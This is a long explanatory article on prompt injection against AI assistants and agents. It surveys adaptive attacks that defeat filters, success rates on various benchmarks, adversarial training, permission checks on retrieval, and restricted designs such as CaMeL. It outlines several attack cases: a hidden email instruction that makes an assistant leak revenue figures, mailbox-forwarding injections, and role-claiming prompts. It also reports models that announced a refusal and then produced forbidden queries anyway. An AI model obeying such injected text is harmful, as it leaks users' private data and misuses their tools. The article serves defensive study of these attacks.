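Most of these defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do everyday tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The percentages in the table come from different tests, so PIGuard, at 71%, isn't necessarily the best of the twelve.

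On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contest participants in 100%. A case counted as a success for the participants if any one of them broke the defence, so a single attacker of average skill would presumably have done much worse.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers other advantages too, including a lot of computing power. The automated attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas Bob gets no such score when he emails Alice and may get no reply at all. But the researchers were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort and computing power that would take. And apart from Google's Model Armor, the filters aren't proprietary, so Bob could practise on his own copy.

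Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and read like routine company policy, so filters strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of honest mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to install and stop careless attackers. However, they found that combining several filters didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

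### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Bob doesn't have to stop after one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, Bob has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and about a 63% chance within 100. To keep his chance within 100 attempts below 1%, the company would need a defence that fails about once in 10,000 attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker and rightly treats this as a meaningful risk.

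But real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model might always fail in 1% of situations and never fail in the rest. Its average failure rate would be 1% after one attempt per situation and still 1% after a hundred. Bob can get closer to the 63% by sending his email to a hundred different companies instead of to Alice a hundred times. The formula also doesn't allow for an attacker who learns from his failures, whose later attempts may work better than his first.

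An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts, and it also depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

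### Success rates in late 2026

Newer models do much better. Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and holds public contests in attacking them. In one contest on indirect prompt injection, 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Gray Swan turns attacks from its contests into a benchmark, and developers report their models' results on it in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

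The following table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 |
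| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI's system card, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI's system card, September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's card, which also gives Opus 5's rate for a single attempt as 0.2%. The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests using 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the last three results. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Kimi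 K3.1 Pro, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

The results from the three sources in the table don't form a single ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 20.0% and 27.0%, so a difference of a few points between two sources may come from the choice of attacks or the settings. Opus 5's 2.0 against Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer. The difference between either of them and Nemotron is far too large to explain this way.

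Even related models can rank differently in robustness from test to test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, a less capable model from the same family. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, however, Sol was the most robust of the family.

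Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is valuable because the company chooses the tests and publishes every result, while most earlier figures came from developers' own reports. Google's model card for Gemini 3, for example, gave no injection rate, according to VentureBeat. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker now lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 8.5% in the table may be out of date.

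In Gray Swan's latest contest, in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. These results suggest that breaking current models takes some skill or persistence. The 2.8% isn't comparable with the injection rates in the table, because the company's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

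### What training has achieved

Nasr and colleagues predicted that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks would fail, but that training could help if it kept producing new attacks as the model improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model learns to attack other models through self-play, with attacker and defender training against each other. OpenAI then uses these attacks to train new models to resist them.

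GPT-6 Astra resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. These tests used GPT-Red, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had already been trained against similar attacks. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. This improvement is proportionally smaller, even allowing for the different ways of counting, but it is better evidence because the attacks came from outside OpenAI.

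Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller collection failed in 11.

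The researchers blame repetition, at least in part. Once a tool had found a trick that worked, it tended to reword it for task after task, so the model learned thousands of versions of a few attacks. The researchers used only forty tasks, and had picked ones that simple attacks had already broken, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of their four setups.

PIPETTE is a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against models trained this way. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The training didn't make the model overcautious. It completed 64.95% of its tasks when there was no attack, up from 61.86% before training. An agent protected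 by the PromptGuard filter blocked one attack slightly more often, but finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the filter removed the data the agent needed along with the attack.

Browser agents have also become much better at resisting prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in about 31% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments before Anthropic added its safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. The second result is for Anthropic's own software, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

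### Why a low rate is no guarantee

An attacker with enough targets can exploit even a low success rate. At Opus 5's 0.2% per attempt, 10,000 malicious emails would produce about 20 successes. This probably overstates the danger from ordinary spam, because most attackers can't write emails as good as the contest entries in the benchmark. But a skilled attacker who finds an email that works can send it to everybody, and the benchmark average doesn't measure how often that particular email would succeed.

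New attacks may also differ from the ones in the test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers have begun to use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, which sells security services, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% success rate that Gray Swan measured.

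The commissioned test had found no successful attacks, but Rehberger later succeeded in attacking Claude Code, which shows how far an attacker's methods can differ from those a test covers. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, puts Rehberger's success rate at roughly 60 to 80%, but the sample was small, so the exact figure is uncertain. Willison (2026) first classified the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case. The agent had taken steps that were reasonable for its task, in an environment the attacker had prepared.

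## Checking permissions before data reaches the model

Filters and training make Alice's assistant less likely to follow Bob's hidden sentence. Software can also check permissions and keep Project X's revenue from reaching the model, without judging Bob's email. Engineers call this kind of check deterministic, because its result doesn't depend on how a request is worded. Filters and training are probabilistic, because they stop an attack only some of the time.

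### A rule for everyone in the conversation

Copilot checks only Alice's rights, so the revenue figures enter the context even when she asks for a letter to someone who isn't allowed to read them. Bhatt and colleagues want the software to admit content only if every participant in the interaction may read it. The participants are the user and all recipients for an email, including anyone copied in, and everyone who can open the file for a shared document.

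Suppose the company has given Bob a guest account that opens one document, and the assistant finds three documents relevant to his email.

| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| D1, the project timetable | Alice, Bob, Charlie |
| D2, the revenue figures | Alice, Charlie |
| D3, Alice's private notes | Alice |

If the software checks only Alice's permissions, all three documents go to the model. Under the participant rule, a reply to Bob can use only D1. A reply to Charlie can use D1 and D2, but only D1 if Alice copies Bob in. In symbols, the software may use document $D$ only when $P \subseteq A(D)$, where $P$ is the set of participants and $A(D)$ is the set of people on $D$'s ACL.

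Bob's hidden sentence still reaches the model, and the search may still look for the revenue. But D2 fails the check, so the model never receives the figure and can't turn it into a date. This protection doesn't depend on how well Bob hid the instruction or how closely Alice reads the draft. The rule also distinguishes Dana's email from Bob's copy of it, provided the software checks the address the reply will go to and ignores the signature.

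Bhatt and colleagues describe this protection as provable, which is fair for the reply to Bob as long as the ACLs are right and the software knows who the participants are. But data can leave in other ways. In an attack like EchoLeak, Alice is the only intended reader of Copilot's answer, so the rule allows her private files into the context, and the attacker gets them through a web address. The rule would stop this only if the attacker counted as a participant because his email was in the context too. Bhatt and colleagues define a participant as "any user involved in the interaction", which could include him. But then a single newsletter among Alice's search results would exclude nearly everything else in her mailbox, so limits on outgoing requests suit this kind of theft better.

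The check also has to cover text already in the context. If Alice asked about the revenue a minute ago in the same chat, the figure is still there when she asks for a reply to Bob, so the software must remove it or start a new context. Agents that pass data to each other need the same check. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) treats each handover separately. An agent may properly hold a value, but a violation occurs when the value reaches a recipient who isn't cleared for it.

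### Where to put the check in a search

A search ranks documents by relevance, regardless of whether the user may read them. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested RAG systems that several organisations share. Without a permission check, 98 to 100% of the test queries returned another organisation's data.

Many systems check permissions after the search. They fetch the closest passages and then remove those the user may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement in which this order exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. Users did not necessarily see those passages, since a working filter removes them before the model answers. But other components may have handled them by then, and a bug in the filter can let them through. Filtering after the search can also leave the model with fewer passages than it could have had. If the search fetches ten passages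 and the user may read only two, the model gets two, even if the next eight in the ranking were all permitted.

The database can instead apply the permissions as part of the query, so that forbidden rows never leave it. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated both designs with 1,000 queries each. Two queries (0.2%) leaked data when the application's own code did the filtering, with bugs typical of such code, and none did when the database filtered. This is weak evidence, since zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. A stronger reason to filter in the database is that an application may query its data in fifty places, and a programmer has to remember the filter in each of them, while the database applies its rule every time.

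*Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate never reads the text of a request, so Bob can't change its decision by rewording his. It applies conditions on roles and relationships that an accountable authority has set. The paper acknowledges that this mechanism isn't new, since companies have controlled access to data by role for decades.

Some RAG systems store knowledge as a network and follow links between items, so a permitted item can lead to a forbidden one. Xu and colleagues describe a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions at every link. The vectors also need protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an attacker can reconstruct most of a text from its vector, so anyone who can read the vector store can in effect read the documents. An ACL on the original file doesn't prevent this. Early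 releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

### Choosing who may use a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model has learned from all its training documents, so the software can't withhold one of them when a user asks a question. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use the model only if they may read every document in its training set. If the company trains a model on D1 and D2, and Bob may read only D1, he can't use the model even to ask about D1. Anyone who can use the model could already have looked up whatever it reveals from those documents.

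A less drastic option is to train on everything but limit what the model learns from any single record. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. But a pay policy may appear in many records, and for $k$ records the limit grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 2.7 for one record and about 22,000 for ten. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a setting strict enough to protect a whole department's files would make the model perform too poorly to be useful.

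With the strict rule, the company has to decide which documents to train on and whom the model should serve. Imagine the users in one column and the documents in another, with a line from each user to every document they may read. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document. Any biclique gives a safe model, because the company can train on its documents and give the result to its users. The example above contains these candidates:

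| Users | Training documents | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | D1 | 3 |
| Alice, Charlie | D1, D2 | 4 |
| Alice | D1, D2, D3 | 3 |

The largest, counted in lines, is Alice and Charlie with D1 and D2. Adding Bob would require removing D2, and adding D3 would require removing Charlie. In a real company, a model for everybody could train only on documents that everybody may read, which probably excludes much of the specialist knowledge that made fine-tuning attractive. Training a separate model for each employee would exclude no documents, but it would be far too expensive.

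If an administrator already knows who should get the model, the software goes through the documents once and keeps those that all of these people may read. Finding the largest biclique without such a list is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct ACL as a possible group of users.
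2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Keep the candidate with the most lines.

The example's three distinct ACLs lead to the three rows of the table, so the shortcut finds the best biclique. It can miss the best one if, for example, one document is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie and another to Alice, Bob and Dana. The shortcut then finds two groups of three people with one document each, but misses Alice and Bob with both documents, which would have four lines instead of three. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well in companies because a few groups usually control access to most files. When it misses the best biclique, the model is less useful than it could have been but no less safe, since every candidate is still a biclique.

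Counting lines is a crude measure of usefulness because a thousand people with ten documents score the same as ten people with a thousand documents. The software therefore lets an administrator set a minimum number of people and of documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to important users or documents in future.

Microsoft sells a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's own files. All the authors worked for Microsoft, and they publish no figures on how many documents customers have to leave out or how well the models perform. Anyone can check the security argument, because it follows from the definition of a biclique, but the claim that the models are still useful needs independent tests.

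The participant rule also applies to these models. When Alice uses one to write to Bob, Bob must also have clearance for its training documents. If he doesn't, the software has to switch to another model. For someone outside the company, this will usually be a general model that wasn't trained on company documents.

### Asking the model to enforce permissions

ACLs take work to maintain, and some developers would rather describe each role in plain English and let a model decide what people in that role may learn. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A model first judges whether someone in the user's role should be asking the question. If so, the system retrieves documents, writes an answer and checks it against the documents. The model then judges whether someone in that role may see the answer.

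Companies rarely share real files and permissions with researchers, so Lorenzo and colleagues used the game Dungeons & Dragons instead, in which each kind of character can cast only certain spells. A wizard could ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The correct decision was to block 261 of the 389 test questions. The best version of the system decided correctly in 85% of cases, compared with 91% for an ordinary filter that matched the user's role to a tag on each spell.

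ARBITER is more convenient than the ordinary filter, but it caught only 91% of the questions it should have blocked, while the filter caught 98%. That means ARBITER let through roughly 23 forbidden answers and the filter about five. The test was also unfair to the filter, because the model knew the game from its original training and could sometimes describe a spell even though the filter had withheld the document. It wouldn't already know a company's payroll. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap may rule out ARBITER where even a few leaks would be unacceptable, and they didn't measure how much its extra steps slow down an answer.

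In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested models on databases, where a decision to permit or refuse a query is clearly right or wrong. Each database had four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. A model had to turn a question into a query, or refuse if the query needed a table or column that the user's role couldn't see. The researchers compared a single model that did the whole task, a pair in which a second model checked the first one's query, and a model they had fine-tuned on permitted and refused examples. They also varied the average length of the access policy from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters. The table shows how often the models wrongly permitted a query.

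| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Writer and checker | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

These rates need some caution because, for long policies, the same results show the checker catching 97.4% of the queries it should have refused, which is hard to reconcile with wrongly permitting 33%. The decline itself looks real, since the F1 score, which counts both missed refusals and unnecessary ones, fell in all three designs. For the writer and checker, it dropped from 0.90 to 0.69.

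Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. The models tested were small or old by today's standards, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, and newer ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to determine the correct answers, by comparing the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. A company that can run such a program has little reason to use a model to check permissions.

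Larger models have trouble with this too. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. In one scenario, an engineer and a personnel director both ask about salaries, but only the director is allowed to know them. Even leading models disclosed more private information as the conversation went on. The researchers trace this partly to training, in which a model normally serves one user. In the systems they tested, everyone's messages arrived under the single label "user".

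Two methods from 2026 intervene inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces recognisably different activations under different permissions. They average the activations for each department to get a reference point. When someone from the sales department asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the sales reference point. If they are close, it leaves them unchanged, and if they are very far, it refuses to answer. In between, it shifts them towards the sales reference point and away from those of other departments.

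Attackers who claimed a more privileged role succeeded in 8 to 10% of attempts against this method, compared with 28 to 31% when the permission rules were only in the prompt. In the main test, the violation rate was 0.5 to 0.9%. That measure counts restricted terms, so it could miss paraphrases. The data were synthetic, and each test was a single question, so the tests couldn't show whether protection weakens over a long conversation.

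An overlapping team, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, makes a more selective change. They found that a change of permissions moves the activations mostly along a small number of directions. PERMIT learns these directions and adjusts the activations only along them:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\mathsf T}(\tilde z - z), \qquad z = Rh$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $R$ extracts the few directions that matter, $\tilde z$ is $z$ corrected for the user's permissions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\alpha$ is too low, information leaks, and if it is too high, the model also suppresses information the user is allowed to see.

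On questions about medical and administrative records, the better version of PERMIT leaked restricted information in 0.0% of cases with one model and 2.5% with another. With the rules only in the prompt, the same models leaked it in 9.0% and 42.2% of cases. When prompts told the first model to pretend that the user was an administrator, the leak rate was 1.0% with PERMIT and 14.0% with the rules only in the prompt. These prompts weren't adaptive attacks like those Nasr and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and they intend PERMIT to strengthen ordinary access control, not replace it. Both methods also rely on other software to supply the user's permissions.

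They do address a real weakness of ACLs when one document mixes material for different readers. *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that filtering whole documents can't solve this, and that a filter can't control what the model infers from the text it receives. If an accountant may see a patient's bill but not the diagnosis, and both are in the same file, a document filter has to withhold both or release both. Software can check each field in a database separately, but with a page of prose, someone has to split the text or the company has to accept a probabilistic method. The company can still check the ACL first, so that a failure exposes one mixed document and not the whole archive.

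*Harness-MU* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by having software decide who has access. The software gives the model the decision as a fact, and the model only plans how to word the answer or refusal. The model is also instructed not to hint that only a certain other user has access, because that would reveal who does.

### What the participant rule costs

Bob asked Alice to suggest a date, and her assistant can't sensibly do so without reading her calendar, which Bob isn't allowed to see. A strict version of the rule blocks this legitimate task along with the attack. The company could let colleagues and guests see when Alice is busy but not why, or the assistant could leave the date for her to fill in. Xu and colleagues note that access and privacy controls for RAG commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality somewhat.

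*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) considers requests that are only partly permitted. The system can refuse the whole request, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask the user to narrow the question. When the system drafts a reply to Bob, it should give the explanation to Alice and leave it out of the draft. The system also has to check permissions before it offers a list of possible matches, because a question such as "Did you mean the takeover of Northwind?" would reveal the takeover.

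Recipients outside the company are a harder case because most of them have no account and appear on no ACL. Under the strict rule, the assistant can use only public material and whatever these recipients have already sent or received. But salespeople often need to tell customers things they don't know. An ACL records who may open a file, which isn't quite the same as who may learn what it says. The sales team wants customers to know the price of a product, for example, but wouldn't let them browse the folder with the price list. The company could mark some documents as cleared for customers, and the participant rule would then work for them too. However, someone would have to mark the documents, and a wrong mark would expose a document to every customer who writes in.

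The rule also enforces any mistakes in the permissions. If an old setting still opens the revenue file to all employees, any employee passes the check. Even when the ACL is correct, the assistant may rely on an outdated version, because many search systems keep their own copy of the permissions. If the system copies them every night and Charlie loses access to D2 at nine in the morning, the assistant may keep using D2 in replies to him all day.

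Delays can be far shorter than that. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's record and the matching update to its vector when the two were stored in separate systems. The delay grows when the system is busy, and storing the record and vector in one database removes it. Other designs make revocation harder. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) organises the search index by who may read each document and leaves handling revoked permissions to future work. The company can't delete D2 on request from a model fine-tuned on it, so it has to stop Charlie from using the model or train a new one.

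An agent that records permissions in its own memory can get them wrong even if nobody has altered the record. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept such a record only if it cited messages from someone who could grant permission. The agents' memory still listed 149 of 2,772 forbidden requests (5.4%) as authorised. The cited person was usually genuine, but the record misstated what they had allowed, for how long, or whether they had since withdrawn permission. In a sample of these cases, agents went ahead with the forbidden action in 58 of 60 trials, but in none of 60 when the researchers replaced the record with an accurate one. An agent that looks up the current ACL before each action avoids this problem.

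Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception to their rule. If Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant may ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob can't read. In their example, Alice approves the draft that leaks the revenue, but a good consent prompt would show her information that is hidden in the draft. For example, "Use the Project X revenue figures in a reply to Bob?" would be an alarming question when Bob has only asked for a meeting.

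The prompt will alarm Alice only if she reads it. Suppose she gets 20 such prompts a day and one a year results from an attack. She will have correctly clicked "yes" thousands of times before the attack, and by then she may be clicking without looking. The company can make prompts rarer by automatically excluding most forbidden documents and letting Alice add one herself if she notices it is missing. This helps because Bob's hidden sentence can trigger a prompt but can't make Alice look for the revenue file.

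Another idea is to have a model answer the prompts for her. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) collected people's permission preferences in their own words and their decisions about hypothetical mobile apps, to test whether models could predict those decisions. The study warns that automating them could reduce people's control over their own data. Automation would also make Alice's consent another probabilistic defence. If the model reads Bob's email before deciding, he can try to manipulate it too.

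## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

Permission checks can keep Project X's revenue away from the model, but Bob may instead want to misuse the tools that Alice's assistant has. David C quotes a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges drop to that party's. A company wouldn't give strangers access to its privileged tools, so a model that reads strangers' email shouldn't have access either.

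Under this rule, Alice's assistant has all her rights until it opens Bob's email. From then on it may do only what Bob could do, so it can't search for the revenue or delete her files. The rule would also have protected Cline, whose agent read problem reports from anyone and could install programs.

The rule is easy to follow when the job is narrow, such as sorting incoming mail into folders, but much harder when Alice wants the assistant to give Bob a useful answer, because it then can't look at her calendar. Dropping privileges also doesn't erase what the model has already read, so the software may have to start a new context.

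### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an older method from security engineering, to find where such limits are needed. A source is any way an attacker can influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. For Alice's assistant, the sources include incoming mail and shared documents, and the sinks include sending mail and deleting files. Engineers look for every path from a source to a sink, then remove each path or add a check to it.

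Data theft also requires access to private data, the third element of Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three can't steal data for an outsider. The company could let one agent read the web but no private files, and let another read private files but send nothing out. Keeping the second agent from sending data out requires care, because images, search requests and background processing of files have all carried data out of Copilot. An agent with no private data can still be used for sabotage, which requires only a source and a tool that changes something.

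### Two restricted designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that achieve this to varying degrees by restricting what the agent can do.

The most restrictive design is the action selector. A shop's chatbot might have three possible actions: show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings, or open the payment settings. The model picks one and never sees the result, so instructions hidden in an order record can't reach it. A dishonest customer can still influence the choice, but only among actions the developers considered safe. This restriction also means the chatbot can't summarise an order or help with a problem nobody foresaw,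 and developers have to build each new action by hand.

The map-reduce design allows the system to read untrusted files. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, instructions hidden in one malicious file could cause the model to collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and may return only "yes" or "no". The agent then gathers the files marked "yes", and another model call writes the email without reading their contents. A malicious file can still be wrongly marked "yes", but an attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice. The design doesn't suit a task such as finding contradictions between two contracts, which requires comparing the files and returning more than "yes" or "no".

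### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, allows more varied tasks. It builds on a 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models, one that plans and uses tools and one that reads untrusted text.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) uses an example much like this one to explain how the system works. Alice asks her assistant to "send the report to the address in these notes".

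1. A planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = read_file("notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
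3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the notes, because the address came from them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy on the tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, then allow or deny the call.

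Suppose Bob can edit the notes and adds an instruction to forward Alice's whole mailbox to him. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text, and the program contains no line that forwards a mailbox.

Bob does better if he tells the quarantined model to return his own address. The program then performs the steps Alice asked for and sends the report to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in the 2023 proposal and added the labels and policies to fix it. One possible policy blocks the email unless the recipient is allowed to read the report. Another has the software ask Alice if the address didn't come from a trusted source.

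The labels record where an address came from, not whether it is correct. Under the second policy, the system also asks Alice about a new customer's real address if it comes from the notes. The first policy also allows the report to go to Bob by mistake if he has permission to read it.

The division also benefits privacy. Finding an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on Alice's own computer could find the address. The company that hosts the larger planning model would then never see her notes.

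### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tests by other researchers support the claim about attacks but show a larger loss of performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents led by an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and defence. One of the defences, Multi-CaMeL, is their own extension of CaMeL. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

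| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less successful, but attacks rarely worked on the newer models even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger adaptive attacks may succeed. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is even less reassuring. The model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks when it wasn't under attack, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

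The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these results show the effect of fixing the plan in advance, not of checking labels. Even without policies, CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a separate test of multi-step professional work, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Much of this loss comes from writing the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a file and change its approach if the format is unexpected. CaMeL's planning model needs the format beforehand, so the testers added a description of every tool's output. Stronger models generally lost less, presumably because they write better programs.

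Policies can further reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning policies on halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking section. This section has only 16 ordinary tasks, so the result may not hold elsewhere. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on the full AgentDojo set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, lets the model keep choosing its next step as it works, and it completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may explain part of the gap.

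### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL can fail when agents work together, even if it protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked a group of three agents to send a summary of the applicants over Slack. The first agent fetched the data, and the orchestrator had the data summarised without its own planning model seeing the text. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its instructions to the third agent. That agent's planning model read the summary as part of a trusted request and added the attacker's email to its program.

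Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the contents of the data channel. The additional drop in score on AssetOpsBench was small, at 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

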